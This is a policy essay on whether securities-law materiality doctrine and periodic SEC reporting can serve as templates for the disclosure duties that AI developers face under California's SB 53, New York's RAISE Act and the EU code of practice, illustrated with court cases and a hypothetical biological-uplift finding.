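# Securities-law materiality and periodic reporting as templates for AI capability disclosure

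## Securities disclosure and AI capability disclosure: what each is for

Securities disclosure rules require a company to describe its business to the public before selling them shares, and to keep describing it for as long as the public holds those shares. In the United States, the rules are based on the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. In capability disclosure, a much newer practice, the developer of an AI model tells a government, an outside evaluator or the public what the model can do, especially anything dangerous it could do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers began doing this voluntarily, and California, New York and the European Union have since written part of the practice into law.

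Securities lawyers have spent ninety years working out which facts a company must report, when, to whom, and what it may withhold. Legislators writing AI laws now face the same questions. Whether they can use the same answers depends on the purposes of the two kinds of disclosure, which differ more than the shared term "disclosure" implies.

### Disclosure instead of approval

Nearly every American state already regulated securities sales when Congress took up the matter in 1933. Many did so by judging the investments themselves, an approach called merit regulation. *State Securities Regulation* (Schwartzman, 1977) explains that a state official studies the shares, the terms of the sale and the company's business, then decides whether the investment is too speculative for the public.

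In his *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, President Franklin Roosevelt (1933) wrote that the federal government should insist that sellers conceal nothing essential from buyers, but should do nothing that anyone could take for a guarantee of a new security's soundness. He added "let the seller also beware" to the old rule of buyer beware. A year later, Kennedy (1934), the SEC's first chairman, told an audience that the Act did not make the government "a judge of values".

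The SEC still works this way. Its staff may check a company's filing against the disclosure rules, but the agency says it does not evaluate the merits of an offering. A company may sell shares in a venture that will probably fail, as long as it tells buyers the truth about the venture.

Defenders of this choice often cite Apple, but it is one case picked with hindsight. SEC commissioner Uyeda recalls in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Modernizing Securities Regulation* (2026) that Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's shares in 1980 because a state rule capped the price at 20 times earnings and Apple's offering price was 90 times. Investors there were at first kept out of what became one of the most valuable technology companies ever. The same cap would also have kept them out of overpriced companies that later failed, and the example doesn't show how many there were.

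Securities disclosure can benefit investors even if hardly any of them read a prospectus. SEC staff argued in a study preserved in the SEC Historical Society's *Background for a Re-examination of Disclosure Policy* (1969) that most investors get the information second-hand, from brokers, advisers and analysts who work through the detail and pass on what it means. The study calls this process filtration. It quotes William O. Douglas, later an SEC chairman, who had argued in 1933 that investors without the time or training to read the documents would still benefit, because experts would read them and the experts' judgment would be reflected in the market price.

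The study also describes a second effect, which doesn't depend on a market: companies tend to correct questionable practices before they have to disclose them. One registration statement of the time reported that officers and directors had been taking interest-free loans from the company, but that they had repaid the loans and the practice had ended. The evidence is testimony from officials who ran the system, with one example they call representative, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is. Some economists doubted the disclosure system as a whole. The study mentions George Stigler's 1964 attack on it but sets it aside as a minority view.

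### What a listed company files

Four documents carry most of the load. The SEC's *Public Companies* describes the last three, and the first is where a company's duties begin:

- **Form S-1**, the registration statement, comes before a first sale of shares to the public and describes the business, its management, the shares on offer and the audited accounts.
- **Form 10-K** is the annual report, with audited financial statements and a discussion of results.
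- **Form 10-Q** is the quarterly report for each of the first three quarters, with unaudited statements.
- **Form 8-K**, the current report, announces a major event such as a bankruptcy or a change of leadership.

All four go into EDGAR, the SEC's free public database.

None of the SEC's forms has a heading for what an AI model can do. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering*, written before Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had filed, lists the financial facts that a registration statement from such a company would reveal: its accumulated losses, the terms of its contracts with cloud and chip suppliers, and its liabilities over training data. Jia notes that the SEC's requirements do not specifically address modern AI risks, so a dangerous capability appears in a filing only if it affects the value of the shares or if omitting it would make another statement misleading.

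### What AI developers disclose

The basic document of capability disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what the tests found and what safeguards the developer added. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they make a case for how much danger their models pose together, including models that only their own staff use.

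California was the first US state to require such disclosure for the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

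Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing the required items can serve as the report. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they define capability thresholds (levels of ability that could make a model catastrophically dangerous) and what they do when a model reaches one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with no meaningful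 human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

New York's law now closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original text defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of more than $5 million on one model and $100 million overall. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. The compute threshold also matches California's, and the Act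 covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, as Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models on the EU market. The chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold,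 and there is no revenue test. Signatories to the safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each such model. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the AI Act binds both companies.

None of the three requires an official's approval before a release. AI legislators have followed Roosevelt in this respect, whether or not they had his 1933 message in mind.

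### Who has to report

Securities reporting duties apply to a company because outsiders hold its shares. In 1934 Congress imposed them on companies listed on an exchange. It extended them in 1936 to companies that had registered a public offering, and in 1964 to unlisted companies with enough assets and shareholders. Companies still become subject to them in roughly these ways, or by volunteering or merging with a company that already reports.

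The shareholder count is the disputed part. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* traces how the threshold has changed. Section 12(g) of the Exchange Act, added in 1964, first applied to companies with 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets. Congress passed the JOBS Act of 2012 to help growing companies stay private longer, and it raised the thresholds to $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders who are not accredited investors (people or institutions that the SEC's rules treat as wealthy or expert enough to look after themselves). The count excludes most shares held by employees.

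Moini argues that the shareholder count no longer tracks a company's importance. A developer with 200 institutional shareholders could be worth $500 billion, have a million businesses depending on it and still have no duty to publish an annual report. When OpenAI's services failed for about 12 hours in June 2025, customer-service tools that other firms had built on them failed too. Moini proposes adding triggers such as valuation or revenue to section 12(g), which would require such a company to report without requiring it to list. Much capital is raised privately; Lee (2020), then an SEC commissioner, put the share at roughly 70%. Moini concedes that the country has lived comfortably with huge private companies such as Cargill and Koch Industries, so the case for treating AI developers differently rests on how deeply other businesses depend on them. The reform would produce audited accounts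 and lists of contracts, and Moini says outright that securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety.

The gap has narrowed because SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Anthropic both listed in 2026, but OpenAI is still private. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially with the SEC for a public offering, adding that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had filed the week before (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft, which the public sees only if the company goes ahead with the offering. In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that safety and alignment should come first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). By December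 1, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion in the meantime at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI's status with the SEC does not affect its duties under SB 53, because the AI laws apply regardless of who owns the company. They use computing power as a rough proxy for what a model may be able to do, and revenue as a measure of which companies can handle the paperwork. The revenue threshold is also partly a result of bargaining. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that a further law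 may then be necessary.

Both systems would largely miss a laboratory with a few rich backers, a very capable model and nothing yet to sell. It would have too few shareholders for section 12(g) and too little revenue to count as a large developer under California's law. It would also owe no transparency report until it released the model, though it would still have to report a critical safety incident to the state.

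### Who reads, and what they can do about it

Shareholders who dislike a company's 10-K can sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls, raising money becomes more expensive, and the managers have a reason to change course. This is why the government can leave the judging to investors, who bear most of the losses when they judge badly.

A person who learns from a system card that a model could help make a pathogen can't escape the risk the way an investor can by selling shares. Even a customer who cancels a subscription remains just as exposed to what other customers do with the model. The California Legislature accordingly intends its reports to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" to dangerous capabilities, with public trust as a further aim. But responding takes powers as well as information, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports,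 no power to hold back a release. The legislature itself says that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Disclosure without a requirement for approval is harder to defend for AI than for securities, because the people who would be harmed never agreed to take the risk, as investors do when they buy shares.

Some features of securities disclosure may still carry over to AI. Independent evaluators and journalists can scrutinize system cards roughly as analysts scrutinize a 10-K, though there is no market price to combine their judgments. Disclosure can also improve a company's practices without a market, because a company that must describe its tests in public has a reason to run decent ones.

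Securities disclosure and AI disclosure also differ in who receives the information. Lee says disclosure puts small investors on a relatively equal footing with large investors and insiders, which it can do only if everyone gets the same document. AI laws deliberately give different audiences different information. The public gets the transparency report, while California's emergency office confidentially receives summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, find the same division in New York. They also find a third audience in Connecticut, where large developers must report to their own officers and directors on employees' warnings about catastrophic risk.

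Competition is one reason to limit public disclosure. Anyone can read a filing on EDGAR or a published system card, and competitors have more reason than most to do so closely. What they learn from an ordinary company's filing costs its shareholders money. What they learn from a capability disclosure might also help them build the same dangerous capability sooner, which would increase the danger to the public that the disclosure was meant to reduce. SB 53's findings list competition among the benefits of transparency, but a later clause lets developers redact their trade secrets.

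## Materiality: how securities law decides what matters

A company knows far more about itself than anyone could read, so a disclosure system needs a way to pick out the facts that matter. Securities law calls these facts "material". Congress and the SEC use the term throughout the statutes and rules, but judges worked out most of its meaning, usually in lawsuits over something a company had left out.

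### The reasonable investor

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from the founder's family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. It then offered its own shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) in exchange for TSC's assets. The two companies recommended the deal to TSC's shareholders in a proxy statement, the document that explains what shareholders are voting on. They did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. They also left out an investment bank's view that the warrants were worth about $3.50 each, although the document listed a market price of $5.25.

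Northway, a TSC shareholder, won in the appeals court, which treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low and held that an omission is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would give the missing fact weight when choosing how to vote. Northway did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. The Court also described a material fact as one whose disclosure a reasonable investor would probably have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

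Shareholders could already read in the proxy statement that National owned 34% of TSC and had five people on its board, so the justices would not call the chairmanship an obviously important addition to the total mix of information. The Court added that the document would indisputably have been misleading if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees. The importance of the warrants was harder to judge. The appeals court calculated that at $3.50 per warrant, holders of TSC's common stock would get a premium of 2% over the market price instead of 22%. The companies used earlier share prices and calculated 14%. The justices left this for a trial, because a jury or trial judge normally decides what a reasonable shareholder would infer. Lawyers drafting a document therefore have to predict that judgment, and they may learn years later that they guessed wrong.

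The Court chose "would" over "might" because it worried that managers who feared liability for every small omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It cited no evidence that this was happening. The risk factors in modern annual reports make the worry seem reasonable, but they may also lead readers to doubt that the higher standard solved the problem.

### One drill core in Ontario

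The test is easiest to apply to events that have already happened. Often, though, the important fact is that something might happen. Courts still handle those cases with a method from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

Texas Gulf Sulphur had been exploring eastern Canada for minerals since 1957. Its aerial surveys found several thousand anomalies, places where the rock conducts electricity unusually well. In November 1963 its geologists spent four days drilling 655 feet into one near Timmins, Ontario. The chief geologist estimated by eye that 599 feet of the core averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc. In December a laboratory roughly confirmed those figures and also found nearly four ounces of silver per ton. Neither the company's geophysicist nor four other experts who testified for the company had ever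 heard of a comparable first hole.

The company controlled only a quarter of the surrounding segment of land. Its president, Claude Stephens, ordered the exploration team to tell nobody about the core, not even other officers and directors. The team hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren core away from the anomaly. The company then spent the winter acquiring the neighboring land and resumed drilling on March 31, 1964.

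Meanwhile, people who knew about the core were buying. They and the outsiders they had reportedly tipped off began with 1,135 shares among them. By the end of March they held 8,235, plus calls (options to buy at a fixed price) on another 12,300. Over the same months, the share price rose from about $17 to $26.

On Saturday, April 11, two New York newspapers carried reports that implied a rich strike. The next day the executive vice president, Charles Fogarty, put out a press release that dismissed the reports as exaggerated. Fogarty said the recent drilling had given only "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required for proper evaluation". Experts for the SEC later calculated that the company had by then found 6.2 to 8.3 million tons of proven ore, though the company's experts denied that anyone could have worked out such a figure at the time. On April 16 the company announced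 a strike of at least 25 million tons. The shares rose from $29.38 at the close on April 15 to $36.38 at the close on April 16, and by May 15 they were selling at $58.25.

The SEC sued under Rule 10b-5, its general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. The trial judge found the first core too "remote" a sign of a mine to be material to a company of that size. The experts had agreed that one core does not establish an ore body. One mining engineer recalled drilling a very attractive first hole, then 52 more around it, and finding no more ore.

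The appeals court accepted those facts and still disagreed. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its likely magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. The judges considered the chance of a mine more than marginal and the potential mine vast, but they did not quantify either.

The judges relied heavily on the insiders' own purchases, which they called the only truly objective evidence that the drill core was material. Some of the buyers had never before bought a call option, or even the company's shares. This is strong evidence, since the people who knew most were risking their own money, but a court has it only when insiders have traded. If no one at Texas Gulf had traded on the discovery, the judges would have had to decide whether it was material from the geological evidence.

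The court's rulings turned on what each person did with the information:

| What happened | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| The company kept the core secret while it acquired land | Lawful. The delay served a valuable corporate purpose, and timing was for managers to judge, within the rules of the SEC and the stock exchanges |
| Insiders who knew about the core bought shares and calls | Unlawful. They had to disclose the information or abstain from trading |
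| A geologist, Kenneth Darke, tipped off outsiders | Unlawful |
| Three senior officers accepted stock options without telling the committee that granted them about the core | Unlawful |
| A director, Francis Coates, ordered 2,000 shares just after the company read its April 16 announcement to reporters | Unlawful, because the news had not yet reached the main financial wire |
| The company issued the April 12 press release | Undecided. The trial judge had to reconsider whether it would have misled a reasonable investor |

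The core was material from the day the geologists examined it. Texas Gulf could lawfully keep it secret all winter, but its officers could not trade on it while it was secret. The majority thought that once the company chose to issue a press release, it should have given the drilling results as of April 10 and let investors draw their own conclusions. Judge Henry Friendly agreed that the release was inadequate, but warned that if careless wording could lead to large damages, most companies would stay silent and let false rumors spread.

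Two of the nine judges dissented. Judge Leonard Moore pointed out that the company had previously drilled 65 equally promising anomalies without finding a deposit worth mining. If it had announced the first core as a great discovery, Moore wrote, the SEC would have accused it of talking up its shares. In some small offerings, SEC rules required companies, until they had done much more testing, to state that no commercial ore body was known. Moore then asked when a large company should report promising results from its research department, since critics would accuse it of concealment if it stayed silent and of misleading them if it announced the results and the work then failed.

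The majority's answer, to publish the basic facts without predictions, works well enough for a drill core, because a mining analyst knows what 8% zinc over 600 feet means. It works less well for a research result that outsiders have no established way to interpret. The bare facts may mean nothing to them, and any explanation reintroduces the predictions.

### Merger talks and the appeal of a fixed line

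Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the balancing method the national rule in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about a merger since September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, saying the denials had kept the price down.

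Basic wanted a fixed rule under which merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed in principle on price and structure. Supporters of this rule argued that most early talks collapse, so news of them would give investors false hope. The Court, quoting a lower court, replied that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot grasp that a deal may fall through. It answered the argument that negotiations need secrecy by saying that secrecy might be a reason to let a company stay quiet, but has no bearing on whether an investor would care about the talks. It conceded that a fixed rule is easier to follow, but a test that makes one event decisive will always catch some unimportant facts and miss some important ones.

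Instead of drawing a fixed line, the Court told judges and juries to weigh evidence of a merger's probability and magnitude. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, lists board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as signs that a merger is probable. To judge magnitude, a court can consider the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. No single event short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make merger talks material.

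The Supreme Court also rejected a rule that would have helped the shareholders. The appeals court had held that once a company denies having talks, even trivial talks become material because they make the denial untrue. The Supreme Court held that a false statement violates Rule 10b-5 only if it misleads people about a material fact. It sent the case back without deciding whether Basic's talks were material.

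The weakest part of the opinion is its brief treatment of a bright-line rule. Such a rule would affect what investors get to read, though the Court said that the argument for clarity served only managers' comfort. A manager who can't tell whether a fact will count as material may disclose it to be safe, adding to the trivia the Court worried about in 1976, or may say as little as possible.

### What a 2% chance is worth

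Suppose a company worth $10 billion learns that there is a 2% chance of a ban on its main product, and that a ban would cut the company's value by 30%, or $3 billion. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss:

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6% of the company's value, which is $60 million.

If investors had assumed a ban was impossible and care only about the average outcome, the news should lower the share price by about 0.6%. Many shares move more than that on a day with no news. A defense lawyer would argue that the risk is therefore immaterial.

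A small expected loss does not by itself make a risk immaterial. None of these opinions contains a cut-off, and the judges spoke of balancing probability and magnitude without saying that a court should multiply them. A 60% chance of losing 1% of an investment has the same expected loss, 0.6%, as a small chance of losing almost a third of it. A reasonable investor might ignore the first risk and still want to know about the second, especially if they have borrowed to buy the shares or have most of their savings in them.

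The figure also depends on what investors already believe. If they already assumed a 2% chance, the disclosure adds nothing to the total mix. If they assumed 0.5%, the price should fall by 0.45% (the extra 1.5 percentage points times 30%).

The expected loss also depends on the period the 2% covers. If 2% is the chance of a ban in each year, the chance of at least one ban in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the expected loss rises to roughly 5.5%, before discounting for the delay.

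The 2% would be the hardest number to defend in court. In the Texas Gulf case, experts for both sides declined to estimate from the first core how much ore lay beyond it, and the court found the core material anyway. Shareholders also tend to sue after the bad event has happened, when a jury will find it hard to believe that the risk was ever only 2%. The calculation is most useful at the extremes. For example, a 2% chance of losing 1% is an expected loss of 0.02%, and a shareholder would need some special reason to call that important.

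### Why a percentage does not settle it

Accountants commonly used a rule of thumb that an error in a company's accounts was immaterial if it changed a figure such as net income by less than 5%. In a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling, then excused them as too small to matter.

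In August 1999 the SEC's staff responded with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (Federal Register, 1999). The staff accepted the 5% figure as a starting point, but wrote that smaller errors could well be material and that companies and auditors had to weigh all the circumstances. For instance, a 1% overstatement might turn a small loss into a small profit, which investors would notice. The percentage can also make an error look more important than it is. After a year of unusually low profits, companies often argue that an error of well over 5% doesn't matter.

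The staff limited the bulletin to errors in financial statements and did not offer it as definitive guidance on materiality elsewhere. In Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts who reviewed the bulletin after 25 years saw no reason to revise it, although some thought people needed better training in applying it. One of those experts, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, was the bulletin's architect.

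Scientific evidence raised the same problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam and did not tell investors it had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Zicam products brought in about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*, so even a modest chance that the reports were right threatened most of the business.

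Matrixx argued that such reports could be material only once there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports* recounts the company's warning that companies would otherwise feel pressure to publish every complaint and would flood the market with unreliable information. This repeated the avalanche argument from 1976, this time to support a fixed threshold. According to the same article, the shares fell 24%, from $13.05 to $9.94, between February 5 and February 6, 2004.

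The Court refused to adopt statistical significance as the line. It reasoned that doctors, regulators and courts often act on evidence of harm that isn't statistically significant, so in some cases reasonable investors would too (Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* quotes the passage). A regulator may pull a product after a handful of alarming cases, long before anyone has run a proper trial, and the share price will fall even if the product turns out to be harmless.

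A few complaints are still not automatically material. Some users of any popular medicine will fall ill for unrelated reasons, and the Court required "something more" than the existence of reports. That could come from the reports' source, content and context. Morgan Lewis's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* stresses that statistical significance remains relevant. At this early stage of the case, the Court decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to proceed, and did not find that Zicam had harmed anyone.

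### Material does not mean "must be disclosed"

Materiality measures how important a fact is, but a company has to disclose a material fact only if some other rule creates a duty to do so. The SEC's forms create such duties item by item. An insider who wants to trade must disclose first, and a company that has made a statement must add any material fact needed to keep the statement from being misleading.

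In *Basic* the U.S. Supreme Court put the general rule in a footnote: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." Basic's legal trouble came from denying the talks. At the hearing, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked the company's lawyer what was wrong with answering "no comment". The lawyer replied that this would do investors a disservice when a company honestly believed that nothing going on inside it explained the trading in its shares. *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, in the Los Angeles Times, raised a practical difficulty at the time: traders may take "no comment" as a yes, so the phrase protects a secret only if the company also uses it when it has nothing to hide.

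Matrixx, too, could stay silent about the reports on Zicam, even if they were material, unless it made a statement about the product that would mislead without them, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains. Matrixx made such a statement when it called any link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". Morgan Lewis notes that the company also implied in a press release that studies had cleared the product, when it had done none on whether Zicam caused loss of smell.

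The gap is even wider when a company ignores a duty altogether. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company's subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulfur, and the International Maritime Organization was about to impose a global limit on sulfur in ship fuel. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Securities Fraud Statute Does Not Proscribe Pure Omissions*, investors alleged that the company had hidden how much of its business depended on that oil. They argued that breaking Item 303, an SEC rule that requires management to describe known trends and uncertainties likely to affect the company's results, was enough for a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements.

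The trial court dismissed the case, the Second Circuit revived it, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the company. Investors cannot sue under that part of the rule over a pure omission, which the Court defined as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence" (Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information (Baker and Dikkers 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). In these terms, Texas Gulf's silence over the winter was a pure omission. Its April press release was at least arguably a half-truth, since everything it said about needing more drilling was accurate.

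The Court found support in the Securities Act of 1933, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* Section 11(a) of that Act lets investors sue when a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require, even if nothing the document says is misleading. The Court reasoned that Congress therefore knew how to ban such pure omissions, but had not done so in the law behind Rule 10b-5. As a result, the same omission can expose a company to a lawsuit when it first sells shares but not when it files a later annual report.

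The investors warned that this would give companies broad immunity for hiding what the SEC requires them to reveal. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303. Both points are true, but the SEC can act only on omissions it discovers, and a company that leaves a subject out entirely gives SEC staff little reason to look.

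## Applying a materiality test to AI capabilities

A law on capability disclosure could borrow the materiality test and base it on what would matter to a reasonable investor, or to some other reader. That choice would determine which findings a developer has to report.

A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion runs a controlled trial of an unreleased model that only its staff can otherwise use. Untrained volunteers succeed at a dangerous biological task far more often with the model than with only a search engine. Nobody has misused the model, the company earns nothing from it, and its engineers expect to add safeguards before releasing it.

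### Three possible readers

A reasonable investor would care about the finding if it threatened the company's value. Suppose the safeguards delay a major release by six months, and the delay costs $20 billion, or 4% of the company's value. Most investors would want to know that. The danger itself is harder to fit into the test. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steals the model and causes a disaster that bankrupts the company, shareholders' expected loss is 0.1% of the company's value, or $500 million. A court could still call the risk material, but the company would have a respectable argument for not disclosing it. Some investors might welcome the trial result, because a model that is good at dangerous biology may also be good at drug discovery.

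*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for relying on investors. It argues that if developers described their risks, including their models' capabilities, in a standard form, markets could assess those risks more accurately and direct capital accordingly. The materiality test doesn't supply the standard form this argument depends on, because it leaves each company to decide what its investors would find important.

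A legislature could instead define a capability finding as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety official would consider it important in deciding what to do. The hypothetical finding would be material on the day the trial ended, regardless of its effect on the company's revenue. The idea of a "total mix" of information also carries over well, because the finding would add much more to what the official knows if no other model gave the same help than if free models already did.

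The phrase "deciding what to do" is hard to apply here because an investor can buy, sell or vote, but officials differ in their powers. California's emergency office can't hold back a release, so it might only decide whether to question the developer or alert other agencies. An official who could stop the release would reasonably want to know much more. Courts would also have no precedents to start from. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, the judges relied on the insiders' share purchases as evidence that the drill core mattered. The nearest equivalent here would be the developer's own precautions, such as cutting the number of staff who can use the model. But if precautions counted as evidence that a finding was reportable, a developer that wanted to stay quiet would have a reason not to take them.

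Another option is double materiality, which comes from the European Union's rules on sustainability reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) divides it into financial materiality, which covers risks that matter to investors, and impact materiality, which covers risks to the people a company's activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. A company reports both. The invented finding would be material because of the possible victims, and the delayed release would be material because of the shareholders.

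American law already requires some disclosure of this kind. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine operators to include safety records in their SEC filings, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries fell afterwards. Double materiality is much broader and leaves the company to judge its own effects on outsiders. The European standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but none specifically addresses AI. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study of reports under these standards, in which companies were less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Companies might overlook the victims of a pathogen in the same way, since those victims might have no connection with the company.

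The safety official seems the best of the three readers for this finding, because an official can receive the details in confidence. Sustainability reports and SEC filings are public, so they would also reach people who might want to carry out the biological task.

### The case for economic effects

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want to keep disclosure aimed at investors but improve the information they receive. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text. It labeled 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The abstract calls about two-thirds of the filings "overwhelmingly positive", but the three labels don't measure how positive a filing was.

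The filings were mostly about business: commercial agreements, financial results and voluntary announcements. They rarely mentioned safety. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each made between 9 and 14 of these filings in almost three years.

The positive tone is weaker evidence than the scarcity of safety news. Companies use 8-Ks to announce deals and results, and the paper gives no comparable figure for filings on other subjects, so filings unrelated to AI might be just as positive. The scarcity of safety news is also hard to interpret, because the number of material incidents companies had to report can't be determined from the data.

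Strauss and colleagues make four proposals to the SEC:

1. Publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material. Examples include systematic model failures, major outages, the loss of another company's model on which a product depends, and significant changes to safety guardrails.
2. Add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modeled on the item for cyberattacks that the SEC created in 2023.
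3. Add a section to Form 10-K on how a company uses AI, who oversees it, what the main risks are, and which outside suppliers of models, data and computing it depends on.
4. Keep bringing cases against fraud and misleading claims, including "AI-washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI.

The proposal would also reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act so that very large private companies have to report. Regulators would count every investor behind a pooled investment vehicle, instead of counting the vehicle as one shareholder as they do now. A company would also have to report once it had raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion over its lifetime.

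Under these proposals, a company would report an AI event because of its effect on "operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". It would report a model that mispriced loans, but not a change to a model by itself. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to ones based on what they call arbitrary technical thresholds and abstract capability. They argue that courts, boards and investors already know how to assess business effects, and that a test based on effects rewards evidence over hype. The test rests on a premise that Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) state more bluntly in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*: AI is a commercial technology whose risks come from competition for profit, and scenarios of runaway superintelligence have no place in corporate filings.

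One limit of this approach is that the company would not have to report the invented finding as an AI incident, because the model has not affected operations, customers or results. If the company later changed its safeguards significantly, the proposed guidance might cover the change, but not necessarily the trial that prompted it. Strauss and colleagues accept that corporate disclosure can't fully address problems such as rapidly changing capabilities.

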